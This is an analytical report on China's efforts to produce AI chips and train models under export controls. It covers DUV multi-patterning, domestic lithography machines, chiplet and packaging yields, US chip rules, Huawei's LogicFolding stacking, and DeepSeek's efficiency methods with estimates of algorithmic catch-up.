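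A ban on new sales would probably be felt slowly, because China's two main memory manufacturers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A ban on servicing would be felt sooner, but it could also help China's own toolmakers. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that Chinese companies would probably hand their ASML machines to a domestic manufacturer, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

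China also relies on foreign suppliers for chipmaking equipment other than lithography machines. Multi-patterning needs many machines for depositing and etching films, and Chinese companies bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from the five leading American and allied suppliers in 2024. Bernstein estimates that domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, but foreign suppliers still hold most of it.

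Huawei has replaced more of its foreign design software, and it designed several phone chips with Chinese tools after losing access to the leading American ones. But Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of standard logic cell in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC offers N6 customers both a compact type and a faster one. They think the narrower choice may reflect SMIC's smaller customer base and the limits of Chinese design software.

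### Chinese lithography machines

China would have to build its own immersion machines to make the DUV route independent. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) announced one in 2023. By 2025 SMIC was testing a machine from another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. The machine was designed for 28 nm chips, but SMIC could use it for 7 nm-class chips with multi-patterning. Sources told the Financial Times that SMIC might in theory make 5 nm chips with it, at a much lower yield.

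In July 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company had begun manufacturing immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to customers including SMIC. Reuters identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. According to the Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The Reuters source added that the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

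The news makes a recent forecast look less plausible than it did in June, but the forecast could still be right about large-scale production. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, points out that only a month before the news, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 equal only about 7% of the DUV machines already in China. JP Morgan analysts also stressed that making a few machines is different from making ones that work accurately and reliably over thousands of wafers.

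The new machines may also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The report cites several people familiar with the matter, and Stanciuc's outlet did not independently verify it. If the report is true, China has replaced ASML as the machine's assembler but still relies on Zeiss for one of the hardest components to make. The sources do not establish whether Aishengna's production machines use the same lenses.

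Huawei is trying to bring the scattered effort together. The Financial Times reported that Huawei invests in lithography suppliers and helps them place their machines in Chinese factories. That help matters because a chipmaker takes a risk when it puts an unproven machine on a production line, but the toolmaker can improve the machine only if someone uses it.

Older types of Chinese machine have more of a track record. *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, a November 2026 article in the state-run Global Times, reports SMEE's claim that its machines have helped factories produce more than 10 million wafers and are available over 92% of the time. These machines have no water under the lens and use longer wavelengths of 248 or 365 nm. By the resolution formula, they cannot print the finest layers of N+3, but they can free imported immersion machines for that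 work.

China is also trying to build EUV machines, which would remove the need for this route. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had completed a prototype but were years from using it in production. Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no completion date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month a start-up founded by Tsinghua University alumni claimed that its EUV light source produced more than 15 watts. It had displayed the source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* compares this with the 250-watt sources ASML introduced for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. The real gap is probably larger, because the start-up seems to have measured the light where it is generated,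 while ASML measures what remains after a mirror has collected it. The company would need another three to five years to bring the source to market, and the rest of the machine would still have to work with it. Epoch AI does not expect China's work on advanced lithography machines to produce results until after 2030.

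## 2022–2026: joining and stacking older-process chips

A chip designer who can't get denser transistors can still put more silicon into each package by placing several dies side by side or stacking them. Neither method needs EUV, but both use more of SMIC's scarce advanced wafers, so their value depends on how much of that silicon ends up in working chips.

### Why smaller dies waste less silicon

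Manufacturing leaves defects scattered across a wafer, and one defect in the wrong place can ruin a die. A larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects occur independently of one another, the share of dies that work is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Here e is about 2.718, and defect density is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area.

Epoch AI bases a worked example on the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with a 137 mm² die. It assumes that 70% of these dies work, which implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect density to an AI chip with 800 mm² of logic.

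| Logic dies in the chip | Yield of each die | Silicon used per working chip |
|---|---|---|
| One of 800 mm² | 12% | 6,400 mm² |
| Two of 400 mm² | 35% | 2,270 mm² |
| Four of 200 mm² | 59% | 1,350 mm² |

One large die therefore needs about 2.8 times as much silicon as two tested half-size dies. The saving comes from testing the dies before joining them. If a factory joined 400 mm² dies at random, both would work only 12% of the time (35% of 35%), which is no better than the single large die.

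The formula exaggerates the penalty for large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies defect-free, and designers include spare circuits. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on, so a die with a few faults can still be used.

The 70% figure is also an assumption. The industry insiders who put the yield at about 40% gave no die size. If they meant dies of about 400 mm², their estimate is close to Epoch AI's example. If they meant phone chips, only about 7% of 400 mm² dies would work.

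### What joining costs

Inside a die, signals travel through fine wires just above the transistors. To reach a neighbouring die, they leave through connections at the edge and cross the interposer. The circuits that send and receive them take up space, and longer wires need more energy because the chip has to charge and discharge them for every signal. If the links are too slow, arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives.

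The edges of the die also become crowded. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so arithmetic capacity grows faster than the room for connections. Links to a second die have to share that room with links to memory and to other chips.

Some packages fail during assembly. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the packages for Huawei's Ascend 910C work. At that rate, the silicon used per working chip in the two-die example rises from 2,270 to about 2,830 mm². A single large die would also need a package to connect it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so only part of this loss comes from splitting the logic. A failed package can also destroy good memory. The 910C has 128 GB of memory, so an 80% packaging yield means using 160 GB for every working chip.

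Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. Foreign companies have outsourced assembly for decades to firms including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, giving those firms experience and scale. Huawei has to rely on domestic packaging instead of TSMC's CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which suggests that a substitute exists. Matching the size of TSMC's packages will be harder. For 2026, TSMC plans packages 5.5 times the size of the largest die a lithography machine can print, rising to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

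### Huawei's Ascend chips

The Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. TSMC made many of these dies. In 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. The 910C shows that Huawei could join two large dies, but it is weak evidence that SMIC could make them at a tolerable cost.

Huawei reduced each die to about 400 mm² for the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield. At the defect density in the example above, 18% of the 910C's dies would work, and a working pair would use about 7,500 mm² of silicon. A working pair for the 950 would use 2,270 mm², less than a third as much.

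The smaller chip is also weaker. Epoch AI counts a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5 in its production estimates. Huawei gives up a little over a third of the performance per chip but gets about twice as much computing power from each wafer. It also has to package and connect more chips to reach the same total.

Nvidia's B300 performs up to 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 2 quadrillion for the 950, but the gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI puts the price of the B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for the version of the 950 with faster memory, which has no authoritative price. At those prices, the B300 performs about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, while the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

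Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, reaching four times the 950's level with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects denser transistors to contribute only about 20%. If the rest came from area alone, the 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, or six to seven dies the size of the 950's. Better circuit design or higher clock speeds would reduce the area needed. Even if Huawei succeeds, the 970 will only come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Nvidia can also join dies, and its dies have denser transistors.

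### Would 14 nm be enough?

SMIC's N+3 process depends on imported DUV machines and demanding multi-patterning. If much older processes could produce competitive AI chips, foreign governments would find this route far harder to block.

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made that claim in a speech on 25 November 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's new 3D hybrid-bonded AI chip rivals Nvidia's 4nm class* reported it as an exclusive, and Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* translates it into English. Wei proposed bonding 14 nm logic directly to 18 nm DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. He said the result could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips, and that a computing centre built this way would use 85% less energy and cost 57% as much as one with a traditional architecture. According to TrendForce (2025), he also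 said the supply chain would be entirely Chinese.

AI chips are often limited by how quickly they can get data from memory. Memory bonded to the face of a logic die can connect across the die's whole area instead of through its edges. Alibaba's research academy and Tsinghua Unigroup demonstrated this in 2022 by stacking 25 nm DRAM on 55 nm logic. According to a talk reported in Semiconductor Digest, the system had a memory bandwidth of 1.38 terabytes per second and ran part of a recommendation system nine times faster than an ordinary processor, with more than 300 times the energy efficiency. But the comparison was with a general-purpose processor, on a task that depends heavily on memory. The faster version of Huawei's Ascend 950 already has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

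Wei has not shown that his proposed chip exists. Tom's Hardware calls it hypothetical and found no evidence for it. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* reports a claimed speed of 120 trillion operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, the chip would do arithmetic at about an eighth of the H100's speed.

Two Nvidia chips give a rough idea of how much silicon the older process would need. The V100, from 2017, uses a 14 nm-class TSMC process and has 21.1 billion transistors on 815 mm², or 26 million per mm². The H100, made with a 4 nm-class process, fits 80 billion into almost the same area, or 98 million per mm². Reproducing the H100 at the V100's density would take about 3,100 mm², nearly four of the largest dies a lithography machine can print.

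Power is another obstacle. The V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws 300 watts, while the H100 performs 989 trillion and draws 700 watts. Eight V100s would match the H100's arithmetic but draw 2,400 watts. Part of the H100's efficiency advantage comes from better design, which a new 14 nm chip could copy, so such a chip should need less power than the V100s for the same arithmetic.

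Even so, Wei's 85% energy saving is hard to accept. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor unit, writes that moving data takes more than 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster (He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*). If that figure is right, Wei's design would have to eliminate nearly all of that energy. But much of the data moves between chips, where bonding memory to logic makes little difference, and arithmetic would take more energy at 14 nm than at 4 nm.

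A chip like Wei's could still be useful for tasks limited by memory. When a language model generates an answer, the system reads the model's stored numbers repeatedly and does relatively little arithmetic each time. The case for using such a chip to train large models is much weaker, because training needs far more arithmetic.

### The US rules on joined chips

The US government has written two rules with joined chips in mind. Its first AI chip controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower links. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density.

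The rule scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needs a licence for export to China if it scores at least 4,800. It also needs one if it scores at least 1,600 and its score divided by its die area in square millimetres is at least 5.92.

The second test prevents buyers from assembling a restricted chip from smaller ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, or 19 per square millimetre. A quarter of an H100 would score just under 4,000 and pass the first test, but its density would still be 19, so it would fail the second.

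The January 2025 rule followed the discovery of TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips. It requires foundries, which make chips for other companies, to presume that any advanced logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. A customer who is not on the list of trusted designers can overcome this presumption if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

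The transistor count includes every die in the package, so splitting a design into chiplets does not lower it. At the density of TSMC's N6 process, 30 billion transistors fill about 280 mm². At the V100's density they fill about 1,160 mm², so a Chinese designer could still order a fairly large chip made with an older process.

Both rules were still in force in early 2026. In January the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for some restricted chips, including Nvidia's H200, but kept the performance-density test. The foundry rule had also stayed in place when the administration decided in May 2025 to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls issued in the same week as the foundry rule.

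These rules limit what Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia or order from TSMC. Washington has little means of enforcing the rules when SMIC makes the dies and another Chinese company packages them, so in those cases it has to rely on equipment controls.

### How LogicFolding works

AMD already stacks extra memory above or below some of its processor dies. Huawei's method, LogicFolding, goes further by splitting a single block of logic between two stacked dies. A short vertical connection can then replace a long horizontal wire across the block.

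This requires hybrid bonding. A factory polishes two wafers very flat, aligns them face to face, presses them together and heats them. The insulating surfaces bond, and the copper pads on each side expand and fuse. Tingbo He reports that the connections in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips are about 10 micrometres apart, which allows fewer than a million per 100 mm². Huawei's first folded phone chip has 50 million connections spaced 1.5 micrometres apart, and 10 to 15% of them carry signals. Because 1.5 micrometres is more than forty times the spacing of N+3's finest wires, Huawei could do the work with 40 nm tools.

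The chip is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in September 2026. Huawei claims that, compared with the unfolded Kirin 9030 Pro, the chip has 54% higher transistor density and its main processor core uses 41% less power for the same performance. It also reports power savings of 58% for the graphics unit and 66% for the neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI software.

Many engineers had expected stacked logic to overheat. Tingbo He replies that most of a chip's power goes into moving signals, and that folding shortens the wires by 20% on typical cores. But her own figures suggest that lower voltage accounts for most of the saving. A chip's power is roughly proportional to:

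capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Shorter wires reduce capacitance, the amount of charge the wires and transistors take up per volt. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, the main core's voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts in the test at equal performance. That alone reduces power to 67% of its former level. A 9% lower clock frequency brings it to 61%, and Huawei measured 59%, so the reduced capacitance contributes very little directly. The shorter wires probably help mainly by giving signals less distance to cover, which lets them arrive on time at a lower voltage.

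Added hardware also explains much of the NPU's result. Huawei replaced one large core and two small ones with four large ones, which can do the same work at a much slower clock and a lower voltage. An unfolded chip with a larger NPU could have saved some of that power, but it would have taken up more area.

When Huawei runs the blocks at full speed, they produce more heat per square millimetre than the old chip did. A phone rarely needs full speed for long, but an AI chip in a data centre may run near full capacity for weeks, so its owner would have to give up some performance or provide better cooling.

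### Why the density figure flatters the stack

Huawei counts the transistors in both dies but divides the total by the area of only one. This measure makes sense for a phone, where space is limited, but it is less useful for comparing manufacturing processes and doesn't show how much silicon SMIC has to make.

Huawei's starting figure of 155 MTr/mm² for the unfolded Kirin 9030 Pro is also higher than other analysts would give. Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113.4 for the chip's process. The table scales Huawei's figure for the folded chip by the ratio between these two numbers to make it comparable with Ahmad and Wagner's figures.

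| | Huawei's count (MTr/mm²) | Ahmad and Wagner's scale (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro, one layer | 155 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, per mm² of footprint | 238 | about 174 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, per mm² of silicon, if both dies fill the footprint | 119 | about 87 |

The folded chip is probably less dense per square millimetre of silicon than the one it replaced. Folding reduced the signal processor's footprint by 40%, for example, but if the block fills both layers, each at 60% of the old area, SMIC has to produce 20% more silicon for it. LogicFolding can make a chip faster and more efficient, but it does not help a company that is short of wafers.

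Other companies' chips look much denser than Huawei's by the same method. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip due in 2026, would reach 460 MTr/mm², compared with 295 for Huawei's 2031 target.

Stacking also adds density more slowly than shrinking transistors. *A review of advances in pixel detectors* (2017), which covers sensors for particle physics, points out that density rises in proportion to the number of layers, whereas halving the size of every feature quadruples it. Physicists had tried both stacking circuits made with a 130 nm process and moving to a single layer at 65 nm, and the finer process proved more effective.

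24 часа's *КМГ* (2026), a report of the launch that relays Chinese state media, repeats the figure of 238 MTr/mm² but calls it a 28% increase on the Kirin 9030 Pro. That would put the older chip at 186 MTr/mm² instead of 155. Huawei's published measurements support the larger increase, from 155.

It is also unclear how much of the logic Huawei folded. Huawei says the main processor, graphics unit and NPU are spread over both dies, but the analysis of die images described in the previous section suggests a logic die joined to a memory die made with an older process. If the analysis is right, the chip is closer to AMD's stacked memory than Huawei's description implies.

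### Tests of the Mate 90

The Chinese review channel Geekerwan tested the folded chip in the Mate 90 Pro Max, which went on sale in October 2026. Báo Mới's *Kiến trúc LogicFolding giúp chip Kirin 9050 Pro* reports that the chip still scored below the best chips from Apple and Qualcomm in benchmarks but did better in games. In *Genshin Impact*, the phone held the maximum frame rate while drawing about 4.2 watts, less than some phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Its efficiency was close to the iPhone 17 Pro Max's.

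The results are encouraging, but the comparison was not strictly equal. *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* (2026), a Russian article on the same tests, notes that the Huawei phone ran *Genshin Impact* at 890p and another game at only 648p, and that results depend on each phone's settings. The Huawei phone was also most efficient in games written for Huawei's own operating system.

The battery test suggests a smaller improvement in everyday use. The phone lasted 9 hours 56 minutes, 1 hour 42 minutes longer than its predecessor. But its battery was 13% larger, so it used about 6% less charge per hour. The screen and other parts also use power, so the chip's saving may have been greater.

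Huawei claims overall performance gains of 31% for the Pro Max, and 27% and 20% for the Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro, which use unfolded chips. The latter two gains suggest that much of the improvement came from software and conventional design, although each figure compares a phone with its own predecessor. The 42% in some headlines refers to a different phone, the Mate XT 2. That phone's predecessor used the Kirin 9020, a generation older than the Kirin 9030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026).

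### From phones to AI chips

Huawei plans to first use LogicFolding in an AI chip in 2030, with the Ascend 990. Until then it can improve the process on phone chips, which are smaller, sell in the tens of millions and draw perhaps 10 watts each, compared with hundreds for an Ascend.

Low yield explains much of the caution. Huawei bonds whole wafers to get such fine connections, so it can't select the good dies first and loses the main advantage of joining separate chiplets. In Epoch AI's example, about half of all stacks made from two phone-sized dies would work, but only 1 to 2% of those made from two 800 mm² dies would. With dies the size of the Ascend 950's, the figure would be about 12%. These figures exclude losses from the bonding itself.

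Huawei could avoid this by bonding tested dies to a wafer one at a time. But Tingbo He writes that the machines that do this are still accurate only to about a micrometre, and LogicFolding needs finer alignment than that as the connections shrink. Spare circuits would help with either method, as they do in ordinary AI chips.

Huawei's density roadmap also depends on steps it has not yet demonstrated. The company expects density to rise from 238 million transistors per mm² in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jump to 400 million in 2031. It describes the 2031 figure as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Two full layers at 155 million per mm² each would reach only 310 million. Ahmad and Wagner think the jump implies a third layer, some use of EUV or a much denser DUV process.

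Nvidia will probably stack logic in its AI chips before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made with TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. If both layers use that process, Epoch AI estimates that the chips would have more than 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, compared with 137 million for the Ascend chips of the time, whose logic would still be in a single layer. The density gap would grow from twofold today to almost fourfold, and stacking, which Huawei adopted to make up for its older process, would have increased the lead of companies with newer ones.

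### Who controls the bonding tools

Export controls do not cover most hybrid bonding machines. Epoch AI lists the equipment for aligning wafers, bonding them, bonding single dies and inspecting the results as uncontrolled, and finds only limited restrictions on the machines that thin wafers. In this respect, Huawei's position is much like Iraq's with electromagnetic separation. But Huawei still needs dies to bond, and SMIC makes those with lithography machines that are subject to controls.

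TechSoda disagrees with Epoch AI about machines that bond single dies to a wafer. It reports that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control them, and gives this as a reason Huawei chose whole-wafer bonding. Sales at Besi, the leading maker of these machines, fit Epoch AI's account better. China's share of Besi's revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Besi also sells other equipment, so the increase does not prove that the bonders reached China.

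According to both accounts, whole-wafer bonders, the type LogicFolding uses, remain available. The main supplier is EV Group, a private Austrian company. China is also developing its own bonders. The toolmaker Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and TechSoda reports that Naura and another Chinese company, Piotech, can supply tools for connections 1.5 micrometres apart.

The controls are tighter on equipment for stacking three or more layers. The middle layers need deep vertical holes filled with copper to carry signals and power through the silicon. Epoch AI lists the machines that fill these holes as controlled. Among suppliers of the machines that etch the holes, America's Lam Research is subject to controls but Japan's Tokyo Electron is not. Huawei can therefore buy what it needs for a two-layer chip, but may need foreign suppliers' cooperation or Chinese replacements to add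 a third layer by 2031.

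## 2024–2026: algorithms that need less compute

A developer that can't get enough computing power can also try to find algorithms that need less of it. Better algorithms require no lithography machine or bonding tool, and others can copy them once they are published. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek claimed that the model, trained on 2,048 Nvidia chips, performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time.

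### How DeepSeek-V3 saves computation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it does arithmetic with its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every parameter, so the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. DeepSeek divided most of the model's layers into many small networks called experts. Each of these layers scores how well its experts suit a token, then sends the token to the eight best matches and to one expert that handles every token. This system can easily overload a few experts while the chips holding the others sit idle. To prevent this, after every training step DeepSeek slightly lowered the selection scores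 of overloaded experts and slightly raised those of underused ones.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from DeepSeek, puts the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many.

Using few parameters at a time reduces arithmetic, but the system still has to hold all 671 billion in memory because any of them may be used for the next token. Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and at first V3's chips spent about as much time on communication as on computation. DeepSeek rearranged the work so that the chips could do both at once. It also sent each token to at most four groups of eight chips, because the links within a group were about three times as fast as those between groups.

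Fast links between chips are still valuable when people use the finished model. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3's theoretical limit is 67 tokens per second for each user with ordinary network links, compared with about 1,200 on Nvidia's system of 72 tightly linked chips.

V3 also needs less memory while it generates text. To choose each new token, a model uses numbers computed from all the earlier tokens, which it stores in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. V3 compresses this cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 was trained to handle, its cache takes up 9 GB, compared with 66 GB for Llama.

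Most of V3's training arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory each number needs and in theory lets the chip multiply twice as fast. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can force the system to round the others too coarsely. DeepSeek limited this by scaling the numbers in small groups. Its chips also added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the engineers moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

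### What the training figure leaves out

DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million H800-hours, equal to 2,048 chips running for about 57 days. Pre-training, in which the model learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the full training would cost $5.576 million.

DeepSeek states that this cost estimate covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and the experiments that compared architectures, algorithms and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and developing that model would add to the cost. Little can be inferred from the assumed rent about the price of buying 2,048 chips, or about whether a Chinese company could still get them.

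The H800, which TSMC made with EUV, was one of the chips with slower links that Nvidia sold in China before the October 2023 rules. V3 therefore shows how much a Chinese lab could do with a fairly small number of advanced foreign chips, but not whether a lab could do the same with chips made without EUV. Training on Huawei's Ascend chips also brings its own difficulties.

### DeepSeek's models of 2026

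DeepSeek's later work concentrates on long texts, which matter for AI agents that have to keep track of many steps. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a text of a million tokens, the larger of two new models, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache.

DeepSeek used more computation to pre-train V4-Pro than V3, rather than using these savings to train with fewer chips. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens, which roughly measures computation, gives about three times V3's total for pre-training.

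*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports cutting the main cache further, to 890 bytes per token, which is about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of what the company's first model needed. Part of the saving comes from sharing one cache among several layers, and part from storing it in 4-bit numbers. Before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro with a third as many parameters in total and a quarter as many active at a time.

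That comparison makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was. The parameter count leaves out another 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory. Including them would raise the total from about a third of V4-Pro's to nearly half. DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, a third more than it used for V4-Pro, and attributes part of the improvement to better training data. All these figures come from DeepSeek.

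### Measuring the yearly gain

One company's models cannot show how quickly the whole field is improving. Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation is needed each year to train a model to a given level. Ho (2026) surveyed the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found that, for pre-training, most put the reduction at several-fold each year.

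The older standard estimate is that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, which halves the computation needed for a given result every seven and a half months. It comes from a 2024 paper, led by the same researcher, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The estimate covers pre-training and leaves out most of the recent progress in teaching pre-trained models to reason.

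Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which a model scores higher if it does well on harder tests. They then assumed that capability depends on training computation as follows:

capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much a model gains from extra computation, and b measures how good the methods are. The estimate of k comes from families of models that Meta trained with one recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family came mostly from computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k gives 1.77, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^1.77).

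The result is sensitive to k, which is estimated from only three families of four models each. The first two Llama families imply 5-fold and 4-fold gains a year, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no gain) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to a 9-fold gain a year.

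A much higher estimate appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It estimates how quickly the computation needed to repeat a leading lab's achievement falls. For each of several levels on a public capability index, the author fitted a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median line showed the computation needed falling 16-fold a year. An average using subjectively chosen weights gave about 60-fold. After allowing for other evidence, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

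Critics thought even the lower end might be too high. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, some objected that newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks and that the test questions may leak into the training data. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, so some of the computation saved in training is needed later, when people use them. But Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

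### Reaching yesterday's frontier

Suppose a lab has 25 times less computation than the leader, a gap that China's shortage of memory makes plausible. If its computation stays fixed while methods improve at a steady rate, the time it needs to match a model the leader has already trained is:

years = ln(25) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to match the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
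| Ho's 2024 paper | 3× | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1.8 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.8 years |

The delay is more uncertain than the table shows. MIRI's range for the following year, 2 to 200 times, would mean a delay of about seven months to more than four and a half years. But if the central estimates are about right, denying a lab most of its computation delays a given capability by one to three years and does not prevent the lab from achieving it.

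### Why the leader moves ahead as well

By the time the smaller lab has matched the old model, the leader will have trained better ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of falling costs. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get more performance for the same money (the performance effect). In their example, an image classifier cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A small firm could afford one at the lower price, but a company willing to spend $1,000 could train something better.

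The formula from the Rosetta Stone paper gives a rough estimate of the remaining gap. If both labs use equally good methods, b cancels out and the difference in capability is k × ln(25), or about 0.54 units, no matter how good the methods become. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the smaller lab would stay about a year behind. Using k from the individual Llama families, the lag would be 8 to 14 months.

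The smaller lab stays a year behind only if its computation grows as fast as the leader's. If its computation stays fixed, the lab gains only about 0.3 units a year from better methods. It would cover the original 0.54 units in 1.8 years, as in the table, but the leader would have gained about one more unit by then.

Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic case that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements. Their definition of efficiency includes both better algorithms and cheaper hardware, and export controls keep much of that hardware from Chinese labs. These labs can read papers from California but cannot buy the latest Nvidia chips on the same terms as their American competitors. The researchers also point out that large investors have historically increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead.

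Larger developers may gain more from the same idea. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run but improves it a thousandfold in a very large one. If much of the progress works this way, a lab with 25 times less computation would save less than the average suggests, and the times in the table would be too short.

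### Secrets, distillation and scarce memory

The argument is weaker if the two labs do not have the same methods. A Chinese lab that found a major improvement and kept it secret could gain on the leader until others rediscovered it. But DeepSeek has published many of its methods in detail, so American labs can use them too. Secrecy can also favour the leader, because a company with more researchers and more computing power for experiments will probably make more discoveries.

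Pilz and colleagues note that a leader also loses its advantage as performance on a task approaches its ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and more compute can hardly improve on that. A Chinese lab could catch up completely on such tasks while remaining behind on harder ones.

A follower can also benefit from computation that somebody else has paid for through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the yearly fall in the computation needed to run a model of a given ability, as developers transfer the skills of each new frontier model to a smaller one.

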